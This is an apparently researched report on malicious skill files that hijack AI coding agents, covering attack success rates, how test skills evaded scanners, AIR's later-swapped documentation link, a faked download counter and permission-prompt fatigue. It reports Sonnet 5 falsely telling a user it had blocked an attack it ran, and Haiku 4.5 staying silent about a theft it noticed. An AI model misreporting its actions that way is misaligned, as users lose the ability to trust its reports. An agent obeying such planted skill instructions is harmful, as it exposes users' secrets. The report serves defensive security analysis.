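The wording of both kinds of policy gave Opus some reason to distrust them, because it resembled something an attacker would write. Each policy began by saying that some actions "may seem ambiguous" but were necessary, and ended with an order in capital letters to comply. The introduction also muddles the warning, since the agent reads that odd-looking actions are necessary just before it reads that one of them is forbidden. A clearer warning might well have worked better, although the researchers tried several other wordings of the permissive policy on Opus without reliable improvement.

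### Crude attacks fail, and disguised ones often don't

In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested software that writes malicious skills automatically. They started with 100 real skills from ClawHub and aimed for four kinds of harm, including stealing secrets and altering files outside the project. For comparison, they wrote openly malicious commands into the same skills.

Claude Code carried out none of the openly malicious commands with any of the four models in the main test, while the automatically written skills succeeded 80.7 percent of the time. Agents also refused or ignored most of the harmful instructions in malicious skills that the researchers collected from public sites.

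The 80.7 percent covers four models run in Claude Code, which also works with other companies' models. Only one of the four, Sonnet 4.6, was a Claude model. The others were GPT-5-mini and two Chinese models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. The rate was 47.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 97.2 percent for GLM-4.7. In a smaller test with 30 skills, it was 29.2 percent for Opus 4.6, 28.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 95.8 percent for DeepSeek-V4-flash.

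Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the malicious script, even if the script did no damage. A sandbox could have blocked the theft in some of these cases. The rates measure how often the model failed to stop an attack, so they are right for comparing models but overstate the danger to a user whose agent is well isolated.

The disguised skills also used scripts and the openly malicious ones didn't, so that comparison can't show how much the wording mattered. In an experiment that better isolates the wording, the researchers took skills and malicious scripts from Skill-Inject and replaced only the handwritten instructions that tell the agent to run the scripts. The average success rate rose from 32.3 to 69.1 percent, and for Sonnet 4.6 from 26.7 to 48.9 percent.

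An attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. Skills that the software developed against GLM-4.7 worked unchanged on Sonnet 4.6 in 35.8 percent of tests, about three quarters of the rate for skills developed against Sonnet itself.

### Few failed attacks were refusals

The study most directly relevant to refusal comes partly from Transurban, an Australian toll road company that wanted to know the risk to its own engineers. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) turned 471 real shell commands into 2,826 malicious skills and tested them on two agents available at the company, Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The skills typically presented the command as a setup step to complete before any other work.

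The attacks succeeded in about 96 percent of runs with Gemini CLI and 72 to 74 percent with Qwen Code. These rates are higher than most of those in Skill-Inject, perhaps partly because Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent declared that it would execute the command.

The agents recognised a threat and refused in only 1.99 percent of the 5,629 runs. Qwen Code explicitly refused on safety grounds in just 13 percent of the attacks that failed against it. More often, it overlooked the command or mentioned it without committing to run it. In another 10 percent of the failed attacks, it declined the command as unrelated to the user's task.

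That last reaction is useful because an agent that sticks to the task doesn't have to work out whether a command is malicious. It may explain why commands that send data out succeeded only 38.5 percent of the time against Qwen Code, compared with 95.5 percent against Gemini CLI. But an attacker can get around it by making the harmful step look like part of the task, as PromptArmor did with the weekly recap.

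The Qwen figures are less certain than the Gemini ones. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and on Qwen's runs their votes agreed no more often than expected by chance. However, the final verdicts matched those of human reviewers well on a sample.

### One real skill, two versions of Opus

Datadog Security Labs also tested Clawsights, the token-stealing leaderboard skill, with its original written instructions. The researchers changed only the upload address, so the token would go to their own server.

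Opus 4.6 refused the skill while running at maximum reasoning. In later tests with the same copy and destination, Opus 4.7 consistently ran the skill without detecting a problem. For this skill, upgrading to a newer model appears to have removed a protection.

The result concerns only one skill, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 was worse at spotting malicious skills in general. Datadog also doesn't report how many times it ran either model or how much reasoning Opus 4.7 was set to use. Reasoning could matter a lot. Evans reported no refusals after making a skill select a weaker model and low effort, though that test changed both at once.

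A small change in judgement could also reverse the answer in the Clawsights case. Many services ask for a token to confirm who the user is, so a model might mistake the upload for an ordinary login. That would be a poor guess, because a leaderboard doesn't need a token that may give access to private code. Opus 4.6 did run the hidden script in 29.2 percent of the SkillJect tests, and Datadog Security Labs cautions against treating its own observation as a guarantee about any version.

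### What is known about newer models

Anthropic has since replaced both versions, first with Opus 4.8 and then with Opus 5. Skill-Inject tested even older models. The rates for all these models are therefore weak evidence about what a user would get today.

Vendors have published newer figures for other attacks. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking, down from 7.03 percent against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither card's section on prompt injection includes a test with malicious skills.

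These improvements may not carry over to a stranger's malicious skill, which falls somewhere between two of Anthropic's tests. One covers prompt injection, which the card limits to instructions hidden in tool results, the material an agent's tools return during a task. The other measures whether Claude Code refuses users who ask for something malicious, which Opus 5 did 89 percent of the time.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) provides some direct evidence that a model can resist one kind of attack but fail to resist the other. Handwritten attacks in web pages failed in all 140 attempts, yet the same models often carried out harmful instructions in skills written for the purpose. The skill tests used Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with a simulated command line, and an attack counted as successful only when the agent completed the harmful goal.

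Academic studies of skills test older models than current products use. In October 2026, *AutoRedClaw* (2026) still reported results for Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw and similar agents. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), from the same month, reports on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. PromptArmor's comparison of four Claude models did include Opus 5, but it used only one skill, which is not enough to estimate a refusal rate.

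## Did skill scanners catch the test skills?

Skill scanners mostly missed the test skills. A scanner examines a skill before anyone installs it, so a good one would stop a malicious skill before a model had to judge it. Between June and August 2026, three security companies published tests in which malicious skills got past every scanner the companies named. Each company had an alternative to promote. Trail of Bits maintains a collection of vetted skills, AIR was about to launch a marketplace, and PromptArmor sells monitoring.

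### What a scanner reads, and when

Most scanners search a skill's files for patterns common in malicious code and have a language model read the skill and judge what it is for. Some also compare the files with known malware.

Scanners usually check a skill when somebody publishes or uploads it. The marketplace skills.sh displays reports from three companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, while ClawHub audits each release itself. A developer can also run an open-source scanner, such as NVIDIA's SkillSpector or Cisco's scanner, on a skill's folder before installing the skill.

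Many useful skills run commands and use passwords, so a scanner cannot reject every skill that does either. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that ClawHub mainly checks whether a skill's name, summary, permissions and contents fit together. For example, a skill for publishing posts may need access to an account, which is fine if its author has disclosed it. A "Pass" on ClawHub means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk.

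The scanners in the three tests checked the submitted files as they were at that time. They did not monitor what happened while the skills were running.

### Four test skills, three of them made in under an hour

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution*, published on 3 June, describes four malicious skills that the company wrote to test Cisco's scanner, ClawHub's detector and the three scanners on skills.sh. Its researchers devised and built three of the skills in less than an hour. Each scanner let at least one of the four skills through.

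ClawHub's two scanners missed openly malicious code because of its position in the file. One cut off the file before the code, and the other, run by the malware-checking service VirusTotal, used a model that seemed to misinterpret the file.

Two more skills put the harmful part in a kind of file that the other scanners did not examine properly. In one, SKILL.md sent the agent to an office document for its real instructions. This reliably got past the pattern searches and often got past the language models. The other skill included a harmless Python script and a compiled version, which people can't easily read. The compiled version also collected the user's environment variables. Cisco's tool reported no findings, and the skills.sh scanners passed the skill too.

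The fourth skill took a few hours to make and had nothing hidden in it. It changed the address from which a developer's machine downloads software packages, and its comments described this as routine setup for a company network. Cisco's tool, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged the address but rated it a low risk. It warned that publishing the address might reveal something about the company's network and that somebody might hijack the address later, but not that the address might already belong to an attacker.

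Trail of Bits found that a legitimate skill can look more suspicious than this malicious one. Anthropic's own skills for Office files include a script that loads compiled code into another program to get around a restriction in some sandboxes. Cisco's language model rated this a low risk based on the explanation in the script. The rating was correct, but the model had also relied on the author's explanation when it rated the malicious skill.

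### Why the attacker can keep trying

The fourth skill took longer because the researchers had to adjust its wording until the scanners accepted it. Trail of Bits argues that the main weakness of scanners is that an attacker can keep changing a skill until it passes a fixed scanner, with almost no penalty for failed attempts.

Suppose a scanner catches nine in ten variations of an attack. If the results are independent, an attacker who tries ten variations has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. Real variations are not independent, since a scanner that catches one will often catch similar ones. But the attacker doesn't have to choose variations at random. Cisco's tool explains each finding, and because it is open source, an attacker can study its rules and test variations without anyone seeing the failures.

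The researchers also submitted a change to Cisco's tool that added a strict mode to reject files the tool cannot scan, which would stop the compiled script. The change also extended the full set of checks, previously limited to Python and Bash, to JavaScript and TypeScript. The researchers described the improvement as limited. The skill with the false explanation met the format rules, and skills can contain many other programming languages.

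OpenClaw has since started rejecting ClawHub skills that contain one of these file types, compiled Python, because a Tencent scanner it uses can't inspect such files until Tencent releases a fix. Rejecting files that the scanner can't read seems the right default, and few legitimate skills would need them.

The post reports scan results but no agent runs, so it does not show how many of the four skills a current model would have carried out. Its claim that scanners "don't work" also goes further than its test supports. Trail of Bits wrote its skills to beat these scanners and inspected some of their source code, which a careless attacker might not do.

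### A skill whose instructions changed after the scan

AIR's test, which the company published on 22 June, did not require anything malicious in the folder. Its skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview users about their brand and build them a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The Hacker News describes what AIR did:

1. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The repository accepted it after a few days.
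2. The skill directed the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a link. AIR controlled the address, but at first the link led to Google's genuine documentation.
3. The scanners AIR tried, from Cisco, NVIDIA and skills.sh, graded the skill safe.
4. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
5. After many people had installed it, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions to download and run a script.
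6. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

The 36,000 stars belonged to the whole repository, so they did not measure this skill's quality, but a user who saw them could easily have assumed they did.

Cherny's GIF skill also fetched its harmful code later, but a careful reader could find the function that fetched it. AIR's skill had only a link and ordinary installation advice. AIR's test was also unusual because it ran the script on the agents of people who had answered an advertisement, rather than on its own machines.

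### What the public traces confirm

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the GitHub records of AIR's skill, including the proposal to add it, the review and the file itself. On 23 September, three months after AIR revealed the test, the file was still in the repository and still linked to the lookalike address.

The file instructs the agent to treat the linked documentation as "the ground truth," to install the software if it is missing, and to spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would give the same instructions for a new and changing product. Only the address was wrong, and a reader would have to know Google's real one to notice.

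These traces confirm that the skill existed, that a popular repository accepted it, and what it instructed agents to do, but not how many agents followed those instructions. The figure of roughly 26,000 comes from AIR alone, which counted the email addresses its script sent back. According to The Hacker News, nobody has independently confirmed AIR's claims that some of the agents were on corporate accounts and that AIR could have taken full control of them all.

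AIR had a strong incentive to report a large number, since it ended its report by promoting its marketplace. Less than three months later, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reported the company's funding for a product that checks skills and other add-ons. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, also from September, says the company "seized control of over 26,000 agents." This overstates what happened, because AIR only collected addresses. What else its script could have done would have depended on each user's permissions and sandbox.

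Scanners might have had some reason to flag the skill even before the page changed. On 19 April, ClawHub (2026) graded a similar landing-page skill, Brand Frontend, "suspicious" with medium confidence. That skill also used Stitch, and the scanner flagged it because it might install packages or ask for a secret key, though its listing declared neither. Nothing shows that AIR wrote Brand Frontend, and an attacker could easily add the missing declarations.

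### The gap between review and run time

A scan can go out of date if the skill's files change afterward, or if something they link to changes while the files stay the same.

Criminals have used the first method on skills.sh. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports on a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs uncovered. The attackers published clean copies of real skills under similar names. After the copies gained users, the attackers added instructions to collect login keys and passwords and send them out. One group of copies had more than 1.7 million installs, though Zenity counts these as downloads, not separate victims.

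Checking every version would at least let a scanner examine the new text. It would not have helped against AIR's second method, because the files in the folder never changed. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation warns that a skill that fetches outside material is risky because the material can change after somebody has vetted the skill.

Even an up-to-date scan can miss a malicious skill from an ordinary criminal. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes TrojanPony, a campaign that has run since July. One of its fake skills was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

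### Anthropic's scanner and a market briefing

Anthropic began scanning skills and plugins in August 2026, and PromptArmor published a way to bypass the scanner by the end of the month. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Claude reviews the contents of a third-party skill when someone uploads or edits it, usually within two minutes, and gives it one of three grades.

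| Grade | What it means | What happens |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Pass | Claude found nothing concerning | The skill installs without a message |
| Warn | Claude could not fully verify the skill | The user can run it after acknowledging a caution |
| Fail | Claude detected malicious content | Anthropic blocks the skill unless someone with the right permission in the organisation allows it |

PromptArmor's skill was presented as a way to write a market briefing from a public data feed. The attacker controlled the feed, and a flaw in the code that produced the briefing let text from the feed run as a command. The scanner had access to the flawed code but not to the malicious command, which was in the feed, and it graded the skill "pass."

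A skill that could turn a stranger's data into commands seems to merit a "warn," Anthropic's grade for skills it cannot fully verify, whether its author was malicious or careless. The scanner's verdict is still partly defensible, since Anthropic describes the scan as a search for skills "built to misuse the access they're given." Honest programmers also make this kind of mistake, and nothing in the folder proved that the author had planted the flaw on purpose.

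PromptArmor then ran the skill in Claude chats with four models. The malicious command found the user's uploaded files and sent them to the attacker's Claude account through the same trusted Anthropic address that PromptArmor had used against Cowork.

| Model | Did it run the malicious command? | What it told the user |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Fable 5 | Yes | It noticed afterwards, a safeguard moved the chat to Opus 4.8, and Claude explained the attack |
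| Sonnet 5 | Yes | It claimed to have detected the attack and not run it |
| Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Nothing, although its reasoning showed that it had noticed |
| Opus 5 | No | It found the command while analysing the data itself |

Sonnet 5 falsely reassured the user, much as Claude had in Datadog Security Labs' test of dynamic context. Haiku 4.5 made no false claim, but it delivered a normal-looking report and did not mention the theft.

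Opus 5 never ran the flawed part of the skill because it used the skill only to fetch the data and did the analysis without the rest of the skill's code. It did not recognize that the skill was malicious. PromptArmor thinks the attack would probably have worked on Opus 5 too if the flaw had been in the fetching code.

The comparison is also uneven. Each model ran at its default reasoning level, which was high for Fable and Opus but medium for Sonnet. PromptArmor ran the skill several times but doesn't say how many times with each model. The three models that ran the command noticed it only because the report happened to list it near the top. An attacker could easily avoid that, and then even Fable 5 might not have noticed anything to explain.

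PromptArmor quotes no reply from Anthropic. Anthropic has since turned the scanner on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October. It is also gradually introducing an "Allow anyway" button, which lets an administrator approve one version of a blocked skill. Anthropic still says the scanner checks a skill when it is uploaded or edited, and warns that a "pass" does not guarantee that the skill is safe.

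Many skills never go through the scanner. It skips skills that were in the organisation before scanning began, skills that users create with Claude, and all skills in organisations with certain privacy arrangements, such as the settings for American health data. Smaller customers don't get the scanner either. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) notes that the Enterprise plan has a minimum of 20 seats, so a company of ten would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs.

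### How much do scanners catch?

The three tests show that a determined attacker can evade a scanner, but they don't measure how many ordinary malicious skills a scanner stops, and there is little evidence on that.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's three scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers with experience in software security examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Individual scanners flagged between 22 and 61 percent of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention.

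These estimates cover everything the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, including privacy and financial concerns, so they are not detection rates for malware. They apply to a pool of 276 skills that the researchers could match exactly to archived copies. Still, a scanner that misses most of what experts flag is a weak substitute for expert review.

Scanners also often disagree with each other. ClawHub's three scanners gave conflicting results for 38 percent of the skills they had all examined (23,702 of 61,990). *Context Matters* (2026) found low agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags.

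Some of this disagreement is useful, because scanners look for different things. In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three scanners on 317 skills labeled malicious in an existing collection and sorted the findings by how each attack worked. About 82 percent of the risks appeared in only one scanner's report. A marketplace should therefore learn more from running several scanners than from running one, although some of the extra findings will be wrong.

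It also has to decide what to do when the scanners disagree. Gao and colleagues describe a skill that passed an access token (a kind of password) to a script. Snyk's scanner rated this high risk and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector passed it with a medium rating for a missing warning, and the other two scanners passed it without mentioning the token.

Rejecting every skill that any scanner flags would stop more attacks, but it would also keep out many harmless skills. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector, with its language model turned off, on their small firm's skills, plugins and settings. It blocked nine of the ten malicious skills they had planted, but it also raised 276 high or critical alarms about the firm's real files, 269 of them false. Some of the false alarms were about security instructions that quoted an attack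 to warn against it.

People who receive that many false alarms may well stop reading them, just as users do with permission prompts.

### The case for a partial filter

A scanner is nevertheless cheap and quick, and it does not have to catch everything to be useful. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 skills are malicious, close to the share that Snyk confirmed in its scan. If a scanner catches 60 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest ones, then 8 malicious and 882 honest skills will pass. The chance that a skill is malicious falls from 2 percent to about 0.9 percent. (The 60 and 10 percent are invented for the example.)

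That is a worthwhile improvement for someone who would install the skill anyway. But the 8 that remain are not a random selection. They probably include skills that attackers tested first, and those may be the more dangerous ones. The improvement also disappears if people install more unfamiliar skills because they passed a scan.

So scanners are best used to reject bad skills, and passing a scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Trail of Bits accepts that better scanners would help "at the margins," but advises against using public marketplaces at all for agents that do sensitive work.

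### Curated collections, fixed versions and checks at run time

As an alternative, Trail of Bits prefers a curated collection, in which an organisation chooses the skills its staff and agents may use. Attackers can then no longer retry easily, because a human reviewer can become suspicious of an author who keeps resubmitting a skill with small changes. The organisation also knows who is responsible for each skill.

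AIR's test shows the limits of curation, however. The popular repository already reviewed submissions, and it accepted the skill. Even a reviewer who followed the link and checked who owned the address would have found genuine documentation. A stricter collection could require authors to put the documentation in the skill's folder, so that the reviewer and the agent read the same text, but those copies would go out of date, which is presumably why authors prefer links.

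Pinning the skills' version would have helped against the campaign Zenity found, where the attackers changed the skills themselves, but not against AIR's link or Cherny's download.

Pinning a version also works only if the agent enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could install different code from the version a marketplace had pinned, because they did not verify what they received. A marketplace could not fully solve this by itself, so AIR advised users to update their agents.

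Run-time checks deal most directly with instructions that arrive after a skill is reviewed, because they examine what the agent does rather than what the skill contained at review. *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control*, a response to AIR's test by Ory, which sells such controls, proposes giving each agent its own identity instead of the employee's full access. The employer would decide what that identity can access and record every action. A hijacked agent could then do less damage, regardless of which page misled it.

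An ordinary sandbox with a short list of permitted addresses might also have stopped AIR's script, unless the user approved the unfamiliar address. It would not have stopped PromptArmor's market briefing skill, which read its data from GitHub and sent the files to Anthropic, because Claude's default settings permitted both. Catching that theft would require an account check like the one Anthropic built for Cowork.

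## What did the user have to do for each attack to work?

In almost every demonstration, the user had to choose the skill, give the agent a task and sometimes approve a command. The table compares the main attacks, leaving out skills that researchers wrote mostly to test scanners.

The last row is an experiment by Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln. MITRE's *ATLAS*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records it step by step. In the other rows, the researchers played the user, so a "yes" in the third column describes the user's part in the test, not a real user's decision.

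| Demonstration | How the skill arrived | Did the user choose it? | What set it off | Approvals after that | Non-default settings | What the user could have seen |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cherny, GIF skill | Altered copy of an Anthropic skill | Yes | A request for a GIF | At least one, to use the skill | Unreported | A clean script, or the added function if they opened its file |
| Schmotz and colleagues, slide skill | Altered copy of an Anthropic skill | Yes | A request to edit a slide | Three | "Don't ask again" for Python commands | A "backup" running |
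| Mitiga, testing skill | Skill added to Cursor | Yes | A request for software tests | Four interactions, contents unreported | Unreported | The upload instruction at the end of the skill |
| Drumm, altered official skill | Installed in Claude Code and Codex | Yes | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | A few extra lines |
| Embrace The Red, invisible text | Altered copy of an OpenAI skill | Yes | The user invoked it | None, because of the setting | Auto-approval for shell commands | Nothing unusual in the file on screen |
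| PromptArmor, Claude Cowork | Word document posing as a skill | Yes, as an upload | A request to analyse files | None | None reported | The upload command, if they expanded a line on screen |
| PromptArmor, Copilot Cowork | Skill found online and uploaded | Yes | A request for a weekly recap | None, but the user had to open a message | None needed | Five bad lines out of 81, then a normal-looking recap |
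| Datadog and Mint, commands the harness runs | Skill on the developer's disk | Yes, or by trusting a repository | Use of the skill | None for those commands | Set by the skill itself | The commands or the script's name, in plain text |
| Evans, pre-approved command | Skill on the developer's disk | Yes, or by trusting a repository | A request to summarize a web page | One, for a harmless step | Set by the skill itself | The settings, in the raw file |
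| O'Reilly, joke skill | Download from a public registry | Yes | The question "what would Elon do?" | One | None reported | A command with a familiar-looking address |

### Where the user's decision came

In seven of the ten rows, the attack starts with somebody installing a particular skill. Cowork needed only an uploaded document. The attacks by Datadog, Mint and Evans could also reach a developer who had trusted a cloned repository without ever looking at the skills in it. (So could most of the other attacks on Claude Code, though the researchers didn't set them up that way.)

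After that first decision, more approvals did not necessarily mean more protection. The user approved three prompts in the slide-editing attack and at least one in the GIF attack, because each prompt described something harmless. O'Reilly's experiment is the only row in which the user clearly had the unwanted command on screen and approved it.

Neither assistant agent asked for approval, although their users are probably the least able to notice a malicious skill. In Copilot Cowork, the user makes only one decision, but PromptArmor notes that a malicious skill can affect later conversations too.

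All this makes the attacks depend heavily on whether people install skills from strangers. O'Reilly tried to find out.

### The joke skill that strangers ran

In January 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot and its marketplace ClawdHub, O'Reilly wrote a skill named "What Would Elon Do?" and published it there. The skill was advertised as a way to think and make decisions like Elon Musk, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

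O'Reilly first set up a web server that recorded every request it received, and registered an address for it made of ClawdHub's name plus an extra word. The skill's instruction to contact this address was in a second file, which the agent read when somebody used the skill. MITRE points out that ClawdHub's listings did not show all of a skill's files, so it was hard for users to review a skill before downloading it.

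The skill also needed to look popular. O'Reilly told the news site The Stack that ClawdHub did not limit how fast downloads could come in or check whether they all came from the same person. A short script pushed the count above 4,000. In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*, O'Reilly adds that ClawdHub encouraged users to sort skills by popularity, and the fake downloads led to real ones.

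A user who had installed the skill asked Claude Code what Elon would do. Claude Code loaded the skill, read its files and followed the instruction, but asked for confirmation before running the command. The confirmation prompt contained the lookalike address. The user confirmed, the command contacted O'Reilly's server, and the user got a message that began "YOU JUST GOT PWNED."

Nothing else happened to the user's machine. O'Reilly, using the account orlyjamie, later replaced the skill with a disarmed version, described in *What Would Elon Do?* as a security awareness demo. The description says the original sent only an anonymous signal, to count how often the skill ran. MITRE lists what a criminal could have done from the same position, including stealing the user's code and passwords or installing malware.

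404 Media says the skill runs in Clawdbot, while MITRE's record is about Claude Code. Both may be right, because the two agents can load the same skills.

### How many people was it?

In a February summary, MITRE (2026) wrote that the research had achieved more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. O'Reilly's script produced that figure, so it measures how easy the counter was to fool, not the number of victims.

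The real number seems to have been far smaller. A count of 16 developers in eight hours has circulated since the experiment. The Stack, which interviewed O'Reilly, confirms that developers in seven countries downloaded the skill before O'Reilly ended the test, but neither its article nor MITRE's step-by-step record gives the number of people. The figure of seven countries is therefore fairly solid, and 16 developers is plausible, but I would not rely on that count.

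The experiment shows that some strangers will install a joke skill and let it run a command, but even an exact count of the machines where this happened wouldn't give the share of people who would do so. The server recorded only machines where the command ran, so it missed people who installed the skill but never used it and people who read the prompt and refused. The faked counter can't supply those numbers.

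It also doesn't show why they said yes. MITRE attributes this to the lookalike address, which a user could easily mistake for ClawdHub's own. O'Reilly blames "permission prompt fatigue" and told The Stack, "By the tenth prompt, you're not reading anymore." A second version of the skill with an obviously unrelated address would have helped separate the two explanations, but O'Reilly doesn't report one.

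Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a later flaw in ClawHub's code that again let anybody fake a skill's popularity by raising its download count without limit. AIR's advertised skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, if AIR's own figure is right, so O'Reilly's small number was probably due more to the short test than to people's caution.

### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic still has the best data on prompts. It reported a 93 percent approval rate in its first account of auto mode, and later reported 97 percent.

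Those percentages are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look, because most prompts concern routine commands, and even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of those. The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence, because most of them approved a plainly dangerous command. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which if anything should have made them more careful. Anthropic also compared the testers' decisions on each command with those of its automated reviewer. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer had allowed.

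Anthropic also has some evidence about people working on their own projects, from real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June. A model graded the flagged sessions and found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Still, manual approval did not stop every harmful action, even when people were working on their own code.

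Many users bypass permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Auto-approval, which Embrace The Red's attack relied on, counts as a non-default setting in the table, but many people work that way. Users also had fewer alternatives when O'Reilly ran the experiment, since auto mode first appeared on 24 March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

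No comparable figures have turned up for Cursor, Codex or Copilot Cowork. Nor did Anthropic test prompts that came from a malicious skill.

### Has a warned user consented?

Anthropic replied to Cherny that users are warned before a skill runs and are responsible for trusting it. This argument has some merit, because adults are entitled to run strange programs on their own computers and no vendor can know whether a user has good reasons to trust an author. A user who was asked and could have refused is also in a different position from one whose computer was attacked without warning.

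The opposing view is that an approval prompt doesn't protect users who can't judge what they're approving. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites the 93 percent figure to argue that human approval is no longer a meaningful safety control.

A prompt protects people only if they refuse it more often for malicious skills than for harmless ones. The generic warning for Cherny's GIF skill could not help them do that, so someone who refused one skill in ten on a vague suspicion would reject a tenth of the harmless skills along with a tenth of the malicious ones.

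A prompt that shows the dangerous command does better, but not by much. Take Anthropic's two refusal rates, 13.6 percent for the planted commands and 3 percent for prompts in general, and suppose that 2 in every 100 commands are dangerous. Among the commands people approve, the share would then be about 1.8 in 100. (The 2 is invented, and the two rates come from different groups of people, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.)

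"No protection" is accurate for the GIF skill but slightly too strong for O'Reilly's. A user who read that prompt slowly could have noticed the extra word in the address, but only if they knew the real address and wondered why telling a joke about Elon Musk required contacting a server.

Anthropic's own engineering work also makes its reply to Cherny harder to defend. Its automated reviewer missed 17 percent of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR," for instance, doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic treats this as a mistake by the reviewer, which found something resembling approval without checking how much it covered.

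By that standard, agreeing to use a GIF skill is hardly agreeing to have every file on the computer encrypted. Anthropic could answer that the user picked the skill and the warning mentioned its code, whereas the reviewer was judging steps that Claude had thought up itself. That is a fair distinction, but it only supports the claim that the user agreed to run some code, which Cherny never disputed.

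O'Reilly told The Stack about another problem with asking the user. The agent may "cheerfully explain" why a dangerous step is necessary, because the malicious skill told it to, and people are used to believing it. To guard against the same risk, Anthropic removes Claude's own messages from what the automated reviewer sees, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. A human who answers a permission prompt, however, has usually just read those messages.

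Better prompts would help in some cases. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, including one that collected full credit card details and made purchases by itself. Almost anyone could judge a prompt that named the shop and the price, but it is much harder to write one that lets an estate agent judge an upload to Anthropic's own address with somebody else's API key.

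A user can also consent only for themselves. The loan estimate exfiltrated from Cowork contained partial Social Security numbers belonging to other people, who had not installed or clicked on anything.

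## How did the vendors answer, and what did they change?

Vendors have responded to malicious skills, and to the flaws such skills can use, in five ways:

- They call the behaviour intended. Anthropic told Cherny this after her report of 30 October 2025 and left it to users to decide which skills to trust.
- They point to a warning in the documentation. Anthropic's advice to install skills only from trusted sources dates from the launch on 16 October 2025. A later version, which ramimac.me's *Spooky Skills* quotes, adds that a malicious skill can act "in ways that don't match the Skill's stated purpose."
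- They fix a flaw. Microsoft confirmed on 19 August 2026 that it had mitigated the hole in Copilot Cowork's sandbox.
- They add a control. Anthropic began scanning uploaded skills in August 2026.
- They say nothing that the researchers report. Datadog Security Labs published its dynamic context attack on 11 May 2026 without a reply from Anthropic, though it names an existing setting that would have blocked the attack.

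A vendor can respond to the same problem in more than one of these ways. Some changes come without an announcement, as when Claude Code began refusing Rehberger's invisible text in February 2026.

### What ran before the user had given trust

Anthropic does treat some attacks through project files as vulnerabilities. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three vulnerabilities that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. In each case, the attacker put a settings file, not a skill, in a repository and waited for a developer to open the project in Claude Code.

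Two of the three vulnerabilities have CVE numbers, which identify them in a public register. CVE-2025-59536 concerned MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to other tools. Claude Code normally asked the user before starting a project's servers, but the project's own settings could approve them in advance. The researchers' test server opened the computer's calculator before the user had answered the trust question. Anthropic fixed this on 22 September 2025, so that a project's servers must wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings.

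CVE-2026-21852 let a project change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, so that they went to an attacker's server. Claude Code made several requests before the user had said whether they trusted the folder, and each one contained the user's API key in plain text. Anthropic fixed this on 28 December 2025, two months after the report, by holding back all requests until the user trusts the folder.

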